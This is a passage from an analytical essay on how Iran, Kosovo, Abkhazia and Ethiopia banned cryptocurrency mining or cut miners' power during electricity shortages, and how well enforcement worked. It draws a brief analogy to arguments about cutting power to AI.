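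The estimates look unreliable. Rouhani's 2,000 MW was more than three times what Tavanir had reported for all mining in January 2021. In December 2021, Mostafa Rajabi Mashhadi, the head of the grid company, put unlicensed mining at just over 600 MW, according to CoinDesk's *Iran Banning Crypto Mining Until March 6 to Save Power* (2021). Hidden mining may have grown quickly in spring and shrunk by winter, but nobody published measurements that show this. The government also disagreed internally. The industry ministry, which issues the licences and had a motive to keep the number low, dismissed another 2021 estimate as "highly exaggerated" because that much power would have run 3 million machines, according to DigitalMoneyBox's *Iran Shuts Down More Illegal Crypto Farms, Bringing Total to Over 5,300*.

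Tavanir offered better evidence in 2025, when national demand fell by 2,400 MW during an internet outage that accompanied the conflict with Israel. The company attributed the drop to more than 900,000 illegal machines going offline. The figures are plausible, at about 2.7 kW per machine, and miners need an internet connection to be paid. But war also closes offices and factories, which may explain some of the drop. A few months later, another official counted only 427,000 machines in the whole country, and seizures could hardly have removed the difference in that time.

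Even if Tavanir's highest estimate is right, at least 80% of the 2025 deficit had other causes. The Iranian newspaper Farhikhtegan (2025) reports that experts gave different explanations for the shortage but all traced it to old faults in electricity policy. The government planned to cut power to homes for two hours a day that summer, but some areas lost power twice a day and businesses fared much worse. *Iran's Power Crisis Is No Accident* (Aslani, 2026), written for an opposition outlet, also blames daily blackouts on decades of neglect. Aslani has obvious reasons to criticise the government, but Farhikhtegan, which is published inside Iran, largely agrees on this point.

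The government blamed drought as well as miners. Rouhani named drought first, and his energy minister apologised for "shortcomings". Hidden mining did strain the grid, which had no reserve margin, and on such a grid the last 2,000 MW of demand can decide whether homes lose power. But the government had caused much of that strain by selling electricity so cheaply, and the low prices also left less money for new power stations.

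### Why hiding pays

Subsidised power in Iran can cost as little as 1 cent per kWh, according to Coinlive's *Iran's Crypto Mining Crackdown Exposes A Nation Trapped Between Profit And Power*. This rough figure comes from a cryptocurrency news site, but it's good enough to show the incentive. The table uses Belov's revenue figures for 6 December 2026 and a hypothetical tariff of 5 cents per kWh for licensed miners.

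| Profit per machine per day | Antminer S21 XP (newer) | Antminer S19K Pro (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, at 1 cent/kWh | $4.27 | $1.62 |
| Licensed, at 5 cents/kWh | $0.77 | −$1.03 |

Mining secretly was the only way an owner could make money from old machines, and with new ones it would earn more than five times as much as mining openly, before counting the risk of losing the machines. Some hidden miners earn even more by using a connection meant for a farm or factory, or by bypassing the meter and paying nothing for electricity.

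Licensed miners also lost working time. Between 26 May 2021 and 22 June 2022, the two seasonal bans kept them off the grid for about 190 of 392 days, and at other times they had to stop during the daily peak. Hidden miners could run day and night, and they also kept their coins.

The loss of coins may matter to the state nearly as much as the loss of power. If all 427,000 machines in the late-2025 estimate were S19K Pros, they would earn about $355 million a year at the revenue per machine on 6 December 2026. Over 95% of them were unlicensed, so very little of that money would have reached the central bank, even though the government had designed its mining scheme to bring in foreign currency.

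### How inspectors find hidden miners

According to figures from the head of Iran's mining oversight programme, given to Iran International, an average Iranian home draws about a quarter of a kilowatt. A mining machine draws as much as a dozen homes, and it runs continuously. Inspectors therefore look for buildings that use far too much electricity, especially abandoned ones with working security cameras. A large farm can also lower the voltage for its neighbours. In the southern city of Ahvaz, residents complained about voltage drops, and inspectors found 108 machines in a disused factory.

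Miners have adapted to these methods. Masih Alavi, who runs a licensed mining company, told Naharnet (2024) that owners rent several apartments and put a few machines in each. They also use virtual private networks to hide the machines' locations from anyone monitoring internet traffic. Others set up in factories, where heavy electricity use looks normal and power is cheap. Allahdad admitted that farms in large industrial areas are hard to identify.

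Tavanir therefore pays for tips. In December 2024 it offered $725 for reporting a farm, and by July 2025 the top reward had risen to 200 million tomans, or about $2,300. An S19K Pro on subsidised power would take almost four years to earn that much at the December 2026 rate, so a neighbour could make more by reporting a few old machines than their owner could by running them for a year. According to Sykes, the government has also used spies to look for miners, who have hidden machines in homes and mosques.

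The authorities have seized many machines using these methods. bne IntelliNews reports that by December 2024 they had taken 265,433 machines from 9,261 farms in three years, or about 29 per farm. In one raid in June 2021, they seized 7,000 machines at a single site. In late 2024 the communications ministry also tried to reduce the supply of new machines by telling large online retailers to remove advertisements for mining equipment and for training in how to use it.

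Yet Iran still had 427,000 active machines in late 2025, over 95% of them unlicensed, by the estimate of Akbar Hasan Beklou, head of Tehran province's electricity distributor, according to ForkLog's *Nearly 400,000 Illegal ASIC Miners Discovered in Iran*. He called the country a "paradise for illegal miners". At the earlier pace of about 88,000 seizures a year, inspectors would need about four and a half years to seize the roughly 406,000 unlicensed machines, even if miners replaced none of them.

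Beklou's inspectors had found only a small part of this. WANA's *Iran ranks fourth in global cryptocurrency mining* reports that they had discovered 104 farms in Tehran province and seized 1,465 machines, with a combined load of 3.4 MW. Those machines drew about 2.3 kilowatts each, while his national estimate implies 3.3. If the seized machines were typical, all 427,000 would use just under 1,000 MW rather than 1,400. Like the earlier estimates, his total is an official's figure for mining that operators try to hide.

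ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, alleges that military and security bodies mine with free electricity and armed guards, and that regulators have been almost powerless to stop them. It cites unnamed sources and a 2022 law that it says let the military build private power stations and lines. Such a law would make large protected farms possible but wouldn't prove that they exist. Officials give a more ordinary account. Beklou blames low prices, and Allahdad describes machines in empty homes, shops and warehouses. Their account may be incomplete, because inspectors can't count machines in protected farms they can't enter. The evidence for protected mining is too weak to estimate how much of it there is.

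### The licence as a list of whom to cut off

Licensed miners objected to the 2021 ban. Some worked in areas with no shortage, and they asked why the government had singled out miners and acted so suddenly. DigitalMoneyBox's *Mining Ban Sparks Negative Reactions From Iran's Crypto Community* also reports that Mohammad Khodadadi, Tavanir's executive for mining, replied that their contracts barred them from buying power at peak times. His answer is fair for peak hours but less convincing for a ban that applied day and night for four months.

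Licensed miners were easy to stop because the state knew their addresses, supplied their power under contract and could withdraw their permits. Rosenberg points out that the energy ministry cannot order hidden miners to shut down at peak demand because it doesn't know where they are. The bans therefore affected licensed miners first, although by Rouhani's figures they used only 13% of the electricity used for mining. Each ban also made a licence less valuable. TechCentral's *Iran bans crypto mining to avoid national load shedding* (2021) warned at the start that the ban could push the licensed minority into the black market.

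Iran's experience weakens the second premise of the argument about AI, that cutting off power to an activity stops it throughout a country. Iran's government was willing to stop mining and imposed bans repeatedly, but it could enforce them quickly only against a small, visible part of the industry. Bans might work better against an activity that can't be split among apartments and disused factories.

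The government drafted higher fines and prison terms for hidden mining in 2022, but parliament was still working on penalties more than four years later. On 2 December 2026, deputies approved the first article of a bill against unauthorised use of electricity, gas and other fuel for mining, according to ПРАЙМ. Offenders would lose their machines and pay two to four times the cost of the energy they had used, and repeat offenders could go to prison. Gas was short again that week, and a vice-president had warned that businesses, power stations and households might face restrictions.

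The fines may not deter many people if courts calculate them from subsidised electricity prices. An S21 XP uses about $320 worth of electricity a year at 1 cent per kWh, so its owner would owe between $640 and $1,280. At the revenue of 6 December, the machine would have made about $1,560 in that year after paying for power. Since this exceeds even the largest fine, the owner would still make a profit before counting the price of the machine. The main deterrents would be prison and the loss of the machine, which both depend on an inspector finding it.

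## Kosovo and Abkhazia: bans where many users do not pay for power and authority is disputed

Iranian miners had cheap electricity, but households in northern Kosovo paid nothing for theirs, and in Abkhazia the price was close to nothing. The authority of both governments is also disputed. Serbia does not recognise Kosovo, and many Serbs in northern Kosovo reject the government in Pristina. Most states regard Abkhazia as part of Georgia, and the territory relies on Russia for money and much of its winter power. Both governments banned mining during a shortage and then struggled to enforce the ban, for different reasons.

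### Kosovo's winter emergency

Kosovo gets more than 90% of its electricity from lignite, a low-grade coal, most of it burned at two old state-owned plants. Hourly demand is about twice as high in winter as in summer because many people heat with electricity, according to *Kosovo's Electricity Sector Challenges and Opportunities* (Di Bella and Thaci, 2023), a staff paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In December 2021 one of the plants shut down while tight gas supplies were raising electricity prices across Europe. Bytyci (2022) reported in *Kosovo bans cryptocurrency mining to save electricity* that by early January Kosovo was importing more than 40% of the energy it used.

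Kosovo was short of money as well as power. Di Bella and Thaci show that the 2022 tariffs allowed about 3 euro cents per kWh for domestic coal power and 18.6 cents for imports, while customers paid an average of 7 cents. As import prices rose, the distribution company ran out of cash and had to cut customers off. On 24 December 2021 the government ordered daily power cuts for 60 days, according to bne IntelliNews. A new technical committee for the emergency recommended a ban on crypto mining, which Economy Minister Artane Rizvanolli announced on 4 January 2022.

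Higher prices would not have stopped miners that winter. One miner with 40 graphics cards told Bytyci that electricity cost about €170 a month and left a profit of about €2,400. If the supplier had charged the import price of 18.6 cents instead of the household tariff of 6.1 cents, the bill would have risen to about €520, and the miner would still have made more than €2,000. Mining pays far less now. At the revenues of 6 December 2026, even the newer of Belov's two machines would have run at a heavy loss at the import price.

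### Free electricity in the north

Mining had boomed in four northern municipalities, North Mitrovica, Zubin Potok, Zvecan and Leposavic, where the mostly Serb residents had not paid for electricity since the 1999 war. RFE/RL's *Used To Free Electricity, Kosovo's Bitcoin Miners Are Now Facing Difficult Times* describes a miner, under the pseudonym Dragan, who kept his machines on the balcony of his flat in North Mitrovica. He made up to €2,000 a month, about five times the average income.

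Free power added little to miners' earnings during a boom, since the miner with 40 graphics cards who paid for electricity spent only about 7% of revenue on it. Free power mattered more when coin prices fell, because it kept old machines profitable.

Different groups have paid for the electricity used in the north. From 2012 to 2017, Kosovo's other customers paid about €40 million for it through their own bills. A Pristina court annulled the decision behind that charge in October 2021, about four years after the charge ended. In the winter of 2017–18, nobody supplied power to match the north's consumption, and according to Di Bella and Thaci, the gap lowered the frequency of the whole continental European grid. When Kosovo's grid operator, KOSTT, joined the European association of grid operators in 2020, it promised to cover the north's consumption, with money from the state budget.

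This arrangement was affordable while imports were cheap. The government in Pristina estimated the north's unpaid bill at about €12 million a year. Di Bella and Thaci projected a cost of 0.5% of GDP, or about €50 million, for the winter of 2022–23 alone. The four municipalities used about 5% of Kosovo's electricity, homes and businesses included, so miners there must have used less than that. But the state was buying the additional power they needed at import prices, and they paid nothing for it.

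At the end of 2022 the government still could not bill the north. Di Bella and Thaci expected the cost to remain a heavy burden on the budget unless Kosovo and Serbia settled the matter in EU-mediated talks.

### What the Kosovo ban achieved

Police had seized nearly 430 machines by 12 January. The largest seizure was of 272 Antminers in Leposavic, in the north, where police also arrested one person. Finance Minister Hekuran Murati said the confiscated equipment used as much electricity as 500 homes, at a cost of €60,000 to €120,000 a month. His figures are plausible for the Leposavic machines. At 3 kilowatts each, they would use about 600,000 kWh a month, costing €111,000 at the import price.

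This was a small gain for the grid. All 430 machines would draw about 1.3 MW, compared with Kosovo's winter demand of more than 1,000 MW. Even Murati's higher figure comes to less than €1.5 million a year, while the government spent about 2% of GDP, or €200 million, on electricity subsidies in 2022.

The estimate that Kosovo hosted only about 0.01% of world mining is probably too low. The world's miners were using 22 GW in late 2025, and 0.01% of that is 2.2 MW. Kosovar police seized machines drawing more than half that much in little over a week, and they are unlikely to have found most of the country's machines so quickly. Still, even a share several times larger would not have changed that winter's power shortage much.

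The ban mattered more politically, because the government had just told paying households to accept daily power cuts and could hardly let other people mine coins with state-funded electricity. "We cannot allow the illegal enrichment of some, at the expense of taxpayers," Murati said. Police raids also extended beyond the north, with machines seized in South Mitrovica and in an area north of Pristina.

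Fear of a raid may have removed more load than the raids did. Dragan told RFE/RL that he was stopping. Losing his equipment, worth €20,000 to €30,000, would have cost him 10 to 15 months of income. Miners who carried on were hard to detect. Ardian Alaj, co-owner of a cryptocurrency exchange in Pristina, said that mining machines use electricity like any refrigerator or stove and cannot be singled out. He exaggerated, because unusually heavy use can give a miner away, as it has in Iran. But presumably nobody checks the meter readings in places where users are not billed.

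The ban's legal basis was weak because Kosovo had no law on mining, and a cryptocurrency bill drafted in October 2021 was still pending. Arber Jashari, a legal expert, argued that the government therefore lacked sufficient grounds for a ban. Alaj pointed out that some owners had imported their machines openly and paid about 29.5% in customs duty and VAT, and other miners had bought theirs on credit. Rizvanolli defended the ban as an emergency measure. The emergency was due to last 60 days, and it is unclear whether the ban continued after it ended.

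Foreign institutions were involved in Kosovo's electricity problem, but none appears to have asked for the ban. The unpaid power was an obstacle in the EU's mediation between Kosovo and Serbia. KOSTT's promise to the other European grid operators gave the government a financial reason to care how much power the north used, whether for mining or heating. The IMF economists recommended higher electricity prices at peak hours, stronger penalties for theft and, as a last resort, power cuts planned to protect economic activity. Their advice did not require Kosovo to single out miners.

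### Abkhazia's on-and-off bans

Abkhazia's main source of power is the Enguri hydroelectric plant, the largest in the Caucasus. The dam is on land that Georgia controls and the control room is in Abkhazia, so the two sides run the plant together. Abkhazia receives 40% of the output. Electricity there has cost as little as half a US cent per kWh, according to *The Other Bitcoin Boom*, published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. At that price, even Belov's older machine would have made about $1.95 in profit on 6 December 2026.

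Miners had arrived in Abkhazia by 2015 or 2016. According to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Abkhazia Lifts Two-Year Ban on Bitcoin Mining, Moves to Regulate the Sector*, the government banned mining in December 2018 after a surge in mining set off an energy crisis, then lifted the ban two years later in the hope of regulating the industry. In December 2020, a new decree again prohibited using electricity for mining and stopped imports of mining machines.

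Many machines were already in the country by then because the first ban had not covered imports. Accentnews' *Russia Is Not Only Trying by Every Means to Seize Abkhazia's Energy* (2020) quotes Tengiz Djopua, a former customs official, who wrote that 43,414 units had entered in nine months of 2020, some in shipping containers of 550 machines each. At 1.4 to 3 kilowatts each, those units would draw 61 to 130 MW, compared with Abkhazia's average load of about 230 MW at the time.

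The customs committee's own figures seem to contradict Djopua's count. The committee valued the mining equipment imported in 2019 and the first half of 2020 at a little over 80 million rubles, which would buy only about 530 machines at the 150,000 rubles that one Abkhaz miner paid in 2024. Either importers declared values that were far too low or Djopua's count was too high. Later electricity use supports his count. After 2020, annual consumption rose from 2 billion to 3 billion kWh, according to JAMnews, a news site that covers the Caucasus. That increase equals a steady 114 MW.

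Abkhazia's parliament extended the temporary mining ban in 2021 and added fines of twenty times the minimum wage for each kilowatt of illegal mining, according to ForkLog's *Abkhazia approves fines and criminal liability for illegal mining*. In April 2022 the cabinet extended the restrictions to the end of that year, according to DigitalMoneyBox's *Abkhazia Extends Crypto Mining Ban Till End of Year*. The authorities also had internet providers block mining sites, but an official quoted in Bitcoin News' *Abkhazia Extends Internet Restrictions for Cryptocurrency Miners* conceded that large farms could use satellite connections.

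By late 2023, Abkhazia's fine for mining was 200,000 rubles, or about $2,200, per kilowatt. The fine for a 3.3-kilowatt machine was therefore more than $7,000, several times what the machine cost. If inspectors had regularly collected such fines, few people would have kept mining. In practice, the authorities stored seized machines in a warehouse and returned some to owners who promised to move their farms out of Abkhazia. Parliament then amended the criminal code so that courts could confiscate the equipment permanently.

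### The 2024 bill and the shooting in parliament

The bans covered only power from the public network, so anyone with a private power plant could mine legally, and Abkhazia has small hydroelectric plants suited to mining. On 16 December 2024 parliament passed the first reading of a bill to ban mining completely, according to Interfax's *Abkhaz Interior Ministry to set up special unit to counter cryptocurrency mining* (2024). Anyone caught with up to five machines would lose them and pay a fine of 50,000 rubles. For more than five, the fine would be 20,000 rubles per machine.

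The bill also provided for one to three years in prison for people who brought in machines and connected them to the grid to consume more than "30 kWh". Interfax presumably means a load of 30 kilowatts, or about nine machines. Under the existing rules, criminal liability began at ten times that level. According to JAMnews' *Abkhazia's "crypto curse"*, the interior minister, Robert Kiut, complained that whenever police found a farm above the limit, several owners would appear and divide the load among them on paper, so that each paid only an administrative fine. Under the new limit, a 300-kilowatt farm would need at least ten such owners to avoid criminal liability.

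A few days after the vote, lawmaker Adgur Kharazia shot two colleagues during a meeting about the ban. Vakhtang Golandzia, who was trying to intervene, died, and Kan Kvarchia was wounded in the arm. RFE/RL's *Lawmaker Shot Dead In Parliament Of Georgia's Breakaway Abkhazia* dates the shooting to 19 December, while Benson's *Abkhazia sees the Kremlin's dark side* (2024) dates it to 18 December.

Witnesses told JAMnews that the argument was over whether to ban all mining or allow it at small hydroelectric plants. Kharazia fiercely opposed mining. But he also had a history of violence, including a detention in 2020 over an injury to an official, and Kvarchia was a leading opponent of an investment deal with Russia that had just brought down the president. Benson considered the motive unclear. The dispute over mining probably set off the shooting, but saying that mining explains it would go too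 far.

In early 2025 the bill for a permanent ban was still waiting for its second reading. It seems not to have become law since, because Abkhazia still relies on temporary measures. Caucasian Knot's *A mining farm was discovered in Abkhazia*, from 2026, states that the country prohibits mining and imports of mining equipment until the end of that year.

### Mining, low water and electric heaters

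Three estimates of how much mining remained agree so closely that they may all come from the same calculation. The energy minister, Dzhansukh Nanba, reported 40 to 45 MW after a test, according to CryptoRank's *Abkhazia says it has shut down all large crypto mining farms*. Caucasus Watch's *Occupied Abkhazia in Crisis* cites Abkhaz media reports of 1 million kWh a day. The head of Chernomorenergo, the state power company, said 350 million kWh, according to JAMnews' *If cryptocurrency mining isn't stopped, Abkhazia will sink into darkness*. The table converts these and other published figures for the Abkhaz grid into a steady load.

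| Load, shortage or change | As officials or media gave it | Steady equivalent (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| All consumption, 2022 peak | almost 3 billion kWh a year | 340 |
| All consumption, late 2025 | almost 2.1 billion kWh a year | 240 |
| Shortage, January–March 2026 | about 300 million kWh | 140 |
| Fall in demand as the weather warmed, early 2025 | from 10 million to 5.5 million kWh a day | 190 |
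| Mining, Nanba | 40–45 MW | 40–45 |
| Mining, Abkhaz media | 1 million kWh a day | 42 |
| Mining, Chernomorenergo | 350 million kWh, taken as a yearly total | 40 |

Mining causes somewhere between 30% and half of Abkhazia's electricity deficit. Officials and journalists often give the higher figure, which compares 350 million kWh of mining with a yearly deficit of 700 to 750 million. That overstates the share because miners run all year, while the deficit comes in the cold months. Between January and March 2026, miners drawing 42 MW would have used about 90 million kWh, or 30% of the shortage that Chernomorenergo expected. That understates the share because some of the water that generates power for miners in autumn would otherwise still be behind the dam in January.

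Heating affects electricity demand more than mining does. According to Caucasus Watch's *Separatist Abkhazia Strengthens Fight Against Cryptocurrency Mining*, Nanba said in March 2025 that warmer weather had cut daily consumption from 10 million to 5.5 million kWh. That drop is more than four times his estimate for all remaining mining. People heat with electricity because it costs them almost nothing, so the low tariff that attracted miners also created the winter peak.

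The severity of Abkhazia's winter power shortages depends on the water level at the Enguri hydroelectric plant, which generates most of its power in spring and summer. When the reservoir fell critically low in December 2024, the plant stopped, and from 11 December residents had electricity for about three hours a day, according to DOSH's *In Abkhazia, the population began to receive electricity for only three hours*. A mining ban could not have made up for the lost output. Breakdowns can also cause outages in any season. On 25 July 2026, a fault at Enguri blacked out all of Abkhazia for part of the morning, Interfax reported.

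The case against miners is stronger for the autumn of 2020. Abkhazia had daily power cuts of up to six hours while mining machines were arriving in large numbers. The season had been rainy, and officials did not blame low water. But the networks were also in terrible condition after years of neglect, and Caucasian Knot's investigation found that Chernomorenergo's own data did not establish how much of the crisis miners had caused.

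### Why the machines kept running

Police in Abkhazia can enter any village, and they raid flats as well as mining farms. JAMnews describes a man in the capital, Sukhumi, whom it calls Beslan. He kept a single mining machine on his balcony and ignored the government's appeal to switch off in the autumn of 2024. The machine drew 3.5 kilowatts, about as much as an oil heater, and he reasoned that he had made up for it by leaving one heater off. That reasoning works only in cold weather, because a heater doesn't run through the summer. Police took the machine while he was at work, and his home was shown on the television crime news.

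Such raids found 2,059 machines in 2024. At 3.3 kilowatts each, roughly the draw of machines at one seized farm, they account for nearly 7 MW. The remaining 40 to 45 MW would mean another 12,000 to 14,000 machines. Recent seizures have been small. The 2026 raid that Caucasian Knot describes found 49 machines in a barn, running on an illegally connected industrial transformer. In September 2026 police took 45 more from a private property in the same district, according to *45 майнинг-аппаратов изъяли в в селе Пакуашь* (2026) from Apsnypress, the Abkhaz state news agency.

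Nanba said that no large farms were still operating. If so, his own estimate of the load would require almost 300 farms as big as the one in the barn, in a territory of about 200,000 people. About two dozen containers of the kind Djopua described could use the same power. So a few large farms that police leave alone would explain the figures at least as well.

Several observers believe that such farms exist. The Democracy Research Institute's *Corrupt and occupation aspects of energy crisis in Abkhazia* (2021) claims that farm owners shared the proceeds with officials and police. The institute is Georgian and hostile to the Abkhaz authorities, and it names nobody. But Inal Khashig, who edits a newspaper in Abkhazia, similarly argues that police and energy officials must already know where the major farms are. Otar Khetsia, the head of the customs committee, told JAMnews, "We don't catch or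 prosecute murderers, so what can be said about miners?" These statements don't prove who owns the farms, but they suggest that harsher penalties alone would change little.

Kosovo had the opposite problem. Its police could enter the north, where they seized 272 machines in a raid on Leposavic, but the state lacked a utility's routine ability to read meters, send bills and disconnect people who don't pay. The only quick way to cut off miners was therefore to cut off whole districts, while Pristina's right to govern them was in dispute. Raids can remove mining farms, but they don't show how much mining remains or stop people from plugging in new machines.

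Abkhazia seems to have lost most of its mining despite poor enforcement of its ban. Caucasian Knot's *The Abkhaz authorities announced the introduction of preferential electricity tariffs* (2025) reports that Energy Minister Batal Mushba said in December 2025 that yearly electricity consumption had fallen by almost a third from its 2022 peak, which he credited to the fight against illegal connections. The fall equals about 100 MW. RUSI notes a steep decline in mining since 2023 in both Abkhazia and Georgia proper, so Abkhaz law can't be the whole explanation. The machines seized in 2024 would account for only a small part of the drop. Owners may have left for places with steadier power, since a machine that gets three hours of electricity a day earns an eighth of its usual income.

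Meters may now be doing more to curb mining than the police. By September 2026 Chernomorenergo had installed about 26,000 meters and was collecting about 70% of what it billed, according to Apsnypress. In October the agency reported that the company's repairs and new meters had cut the load by 30–40%. That figure comes from the government's own news agency, and reduced mining can't account for all of it, since people who start to pay for electricity also use fewer heaters. But meters can work against any miner, whoever he is, if the company dares to bill him.

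### Russia's hold on Abkhazia's electricity

No foreign state appears to have demanded a mining ban in Abkhazia either. But Russia did more than any miner to turn the December 2024 shortage into the crisis that led to the bill.

Russia paid Abkhazia's public salaries until September 2024. It wanted an agreement that would give Russian investors eight years free of property and profit taxes, among other privileges, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Abkhazia's Parliament votes down controversial investment agreement with Russia*. Protesters stormed government buildings on 15 November to stop the deal. President Aslan Bzhania resigned four days later, and parliament rejected the deal on 3 December. By 6 December Russia had suspended nearly all its funding except pensions.

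Accounts of the power cuts differ slightly. Vartanyan (2025), in *Moscow Has Run Out of Patience in Abkhazia*, writes that Russia retaliated by cutting off the power, citing unpaid bills. Benson puts more weight on low water at Enguri and says Abkhazia could not afford Russian electricity without Russian money. Power cost 8 to 10 million rubles for a night and about 30 million for a day, so for a time the government bought it only for the nights. In both accounts, Abkhazia lost power because Russia withheld help it had given in earlier winters.

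Russia relented on 23 December and began sending 327 million kWh of free electricity. Chernomorenergo expected this to last only until about 18 February, even with power cuts of six hours a day. Miners drawing 42 MW around the clock would have used about a sixth of that electricity by then, so Russia had a motive to want mining stopped. Yet its only known demands concerned investment and politics, and its officials openly backed Badra Gunba, the acting president, in the election that February. After he won, he asked Vladimir Putin for more free power and received it until mid-April. The next January he again had to negotiate in Moscow for an extension, according to Caucasian Knot's *The deadline for electricity supplies from Russia to Abkhazia has been extended* (2026).

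The claim that governments turn against miners without outside pressure therefore needs qualifying in Abkhazia. The bans of 2018 and 2020 came years before the quarrel over investment, and shortages at home are enough to explain them. The 2024 bill was also a domestic choice, but parliament made it while Russia was putting pressure on the territory for other reasons. A patron with that much control over the power supply could also keep a favoured user running by paying for enough electricity. In 2021 Abkhazia's economy minister hoped for a similar arrangement, with extra Russian supplies and official sites where miners could connect legally.

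Abkhazia has agreed to buy Russian electricity on commercial terms if it runs short in the winter of 2026–27. It had not needed any by early November because the reservoir was almost 44 metres higher than a year before, according to the Russian energy news site Pronedra (2026). The temporary ban on mining expires on 31 December.

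## Ethiopia and Russia's regions: cutting miners who pay their bills

Many miners in Iran, northern Kosovo and Abkhazia stole electricity or paid very little for it. Perhaps governments acted against them for that reason, and a large user that paid its bills would have kept its supply even in a shortage. Kazakhstan's registered miners paid for their power and still lost it, but they brought the state little money. Ethiopia is a better test because miners there paid in dollars and became the state power company's largest source of revenue.

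### Spare hydropower for dollars

Ethiopia prohibits trading in cryptocurrency, but in 2022 it began to allow "data mining" and "high-performance computing", categories that include Bitcoin mining. Awol (2025) reports in *Ethiopia Flirts with a ‘Kazakhstan Moment’ as Bitcoin Miners Weigh Exit* that at least 21 mining firms had licences by early 2024, all but two of them Chinese. They paid a flat rate of about 3.14 US cents per kWh, and the rules required them to pay in dollars. Ethiopia badly needs dollars because it imports far more than it exports (Il Post, *L'Etiopia sta staccando la corrente alle aziende che estraggono criptovalute*, 2026).

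Sales to miners grew much faster than the state-owned utility, Ethiopian Electric Power (EEP), had planned. According to Nanyang Technological University (2025), EEP earned $55 million from miners in one year, forecast $123 million for the next, and received $220 million. In the financial year that ended in July 2026, miners paid more than $300 million, about 35% of EEP's revenue, according to Capital Newspaper's *El Niño drought threatens Ethiopian power supply to crypto miners* (2026). Il Post puts the share at about 30%.

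As a group, these miners seem to have paid for what they used. Addis Insight's *Ethiopia Halts New Crypto Mining Power Deals to Prioritize Domestic Energy Needs* reports that EEP generated 25.18 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024/25 and that miners took 27% of the supply, or about 6.8 TWh. At 3.14 cents per kWh, that would cost $213 million, close to the $220 million EEP received.

Miners used almost a third of the electricity that Ethiopia produced, which is much less than a third of what its power stations could produce with full reservoirs. Their payments for 2025/26 suggest an average draw of about 850 to 1,100 MW. Capital Newspaper also reports that miners at full load use nearly a third of Ethiopia's installed capacity of 9,752 MW, but they can't normally use that much. Drawing a third of that capacity all year would take 28 TWh, more than the whole country generated in 2024/25.

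### A freeze, then higher prices

EEP decided to stop accepting new miners a year before the drought. TheEnergyMag's *Ethiopia Intends to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining Citing Grid Strain* (2025) reports that EEP's chief executive, Ashebir Balcha, said on 7 August 2025 that the company would sign no more mining contracts and intended to end existing ones. He called mining a temporary way to earn foreign currency. At the time, 25 mining firms were operating and 20 were waiting for approval. The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, which can generate more than 5,000 MW, was about to open, but Ashebir said the country could not supply more miners without endangering households and important industries.

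Government officials took different positions. A few weeks later, the state minister of finance said miners were still welcome if they used "stranded" energy, meaning power that the grid could not deliver to anyone else or that nobody else wanted.

Mining continued to grow despite the freeze on new contracts. By September 2026, EEP had contracts with 39 mining companies, and 31 of them were operating, six more than a year earlier. The new operators had presumably signed before the freeze.

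EEP kept the existing contracts too, but charged more. In a letter dated 27 October 2025, it told miners that a new tariff would replace the flat rate on 1 December. The table gives the rates Addis Fortune reported.

| US cents per kWh | Average | Evening peak | Early morning | Other hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until 30 November 2025 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| 1 December 2025 – 7 July 2026 | 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
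| 8 July 2026 – 7 July 2027 | 5 | 6.3 | 5.55 | 4.65 |
| 8 July 2027 – July 2028 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 6.45 | 6.35 |

The first step, in December, raised the average price by about a tenth once tax is counted, rather than the 30% that miners complained of. The new rates include 15% VAT and a small regulatory fee, while miners had been paying about 3.6 cents with tax added to the old rate. The last step will bring the total increase to about 80%.

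QRB Labs, an Ethiopian mining company, warned that half of the country's mining could become unprofitable by mid-2026 and more than 90% by 2027. It was hoping to negotiate a lower price, so it had a reason to sound alarmed. The mid-2026 forecast looks wrong, since more firms were operating in September 2026 than before the price rise and EEP's income from them had grown.

At the revenues Belov reported for 6 December 2026, the newer of his two machines would break even at 5.9 cents per kWh. Its owner would therefore switch it off during Ethiopia's evening peak and run it the rest of the day. From July 2027, electricity will cost more than 5.9 cents per kWh at every hour. Unless mining revenue recovers, the tariff would then make even this machine unprofitable, even without a ban.

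### The drought and the cut to 23%

Hydroelectric dams supply about 95% of Ethiopia's electricity, and their reservoirs fill mainly in July and August. In 2026 the rains came late and weak, and forecasts were for at least 20% less water. EEP had promised miners 98% of their contracted power, so it reduced their supply from that level to 75%, then 50%, then 23%. *Ethiopia Cuts Power Supply to Data Mining Firms by 75%, CEO Reveals* (Yaregal, 2026) reports that Ashebir disclosed the last figure on 28 August.

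Ashebir called the cuts deliberate and pre-emptive. EEP was saving water for the dry months, so it acted before blackouts began, unlike Iran and Kazakhstan. Miners complained, but he said EEP would not restore their supply while "leaving our people in the dark".

Cutting miners' power could make up for most of what Ethiopia's grid would lose in a drought, which made the miners valuable to EEP as customers it could switch off. At the rate of July to early October 2026, Ethiopia generates about 30 TWh a year, so 20% less water would reduce output by roughly 6 TWh if output fell in proportion. Holding miners at 23% instead of 98% for a year would save between 5.7 and 7.3 TWh, based on their previous use. Iran's licensed miners, by contrast, used too little power for their removal to make much difference.

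It is less obvious why EEP would cut its best customers. One reason is that miners brought in a lot of money only because they used so much power. In 2024/25 EEP earned $118 million by exporting about 7% of its electricity. That is roughly 6.7 cents per kWh, more than twice what miners paid. Ashebir named both mining and exports as "secondary priorities" behind the public and domestic industry, but in practice EEP treated exports better. It said it meant to honour its contracts with neighbouring countries, and exports rose to 9% of output in the quarter after July 2026. Those contracts gave EEP another reason to cut miners, although no neighbour appears to have asked it to.

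Miners also had little support in the country. Nearly half of Ethiopians have no electricity. Most mining firms employ only 50 to 100 people, so the 25 operating in 2025 probably provided no more than about 2,500 jobs while using over a quarter of the country's power. Almost all the firms were foreign. In a dry year, the government would find it hard to defend supplying them ahead of homes and factories.

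Still, the revenue probably delayed the cuts to miners. EEP announced in August 2025 that it wanted to end their contracts, then published a price schedule for them that runs to 2028, which makes little sense unless it expected to keep selling to them. In November its communications director was still praising the $82 million they had paid in three months. The new dam may also have helped miners by postponing EEP's choice. But once water ran short, EEP cut its largest source of revenue by three quarters within a few months.

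### What the contracts were worth

EEP's power purchase agreements were supposed to give miners a stable price as well as a steady supply. TheEnergyMag's *Bitdeer Expands into Ethiopia, Pauses Disclosure of Bitcoin Chip Capacity* (2025) describes a four-year agreement for a 50 MW site at about 3.6 cents per kWh. Kal Kassa, an advocate for the industry, told Addis Fortune that EEP had promised miners not to raise the price for five years, but that the agreements allowed changes for financial reasons. EEP raised the price before many of the contracts were two years old.

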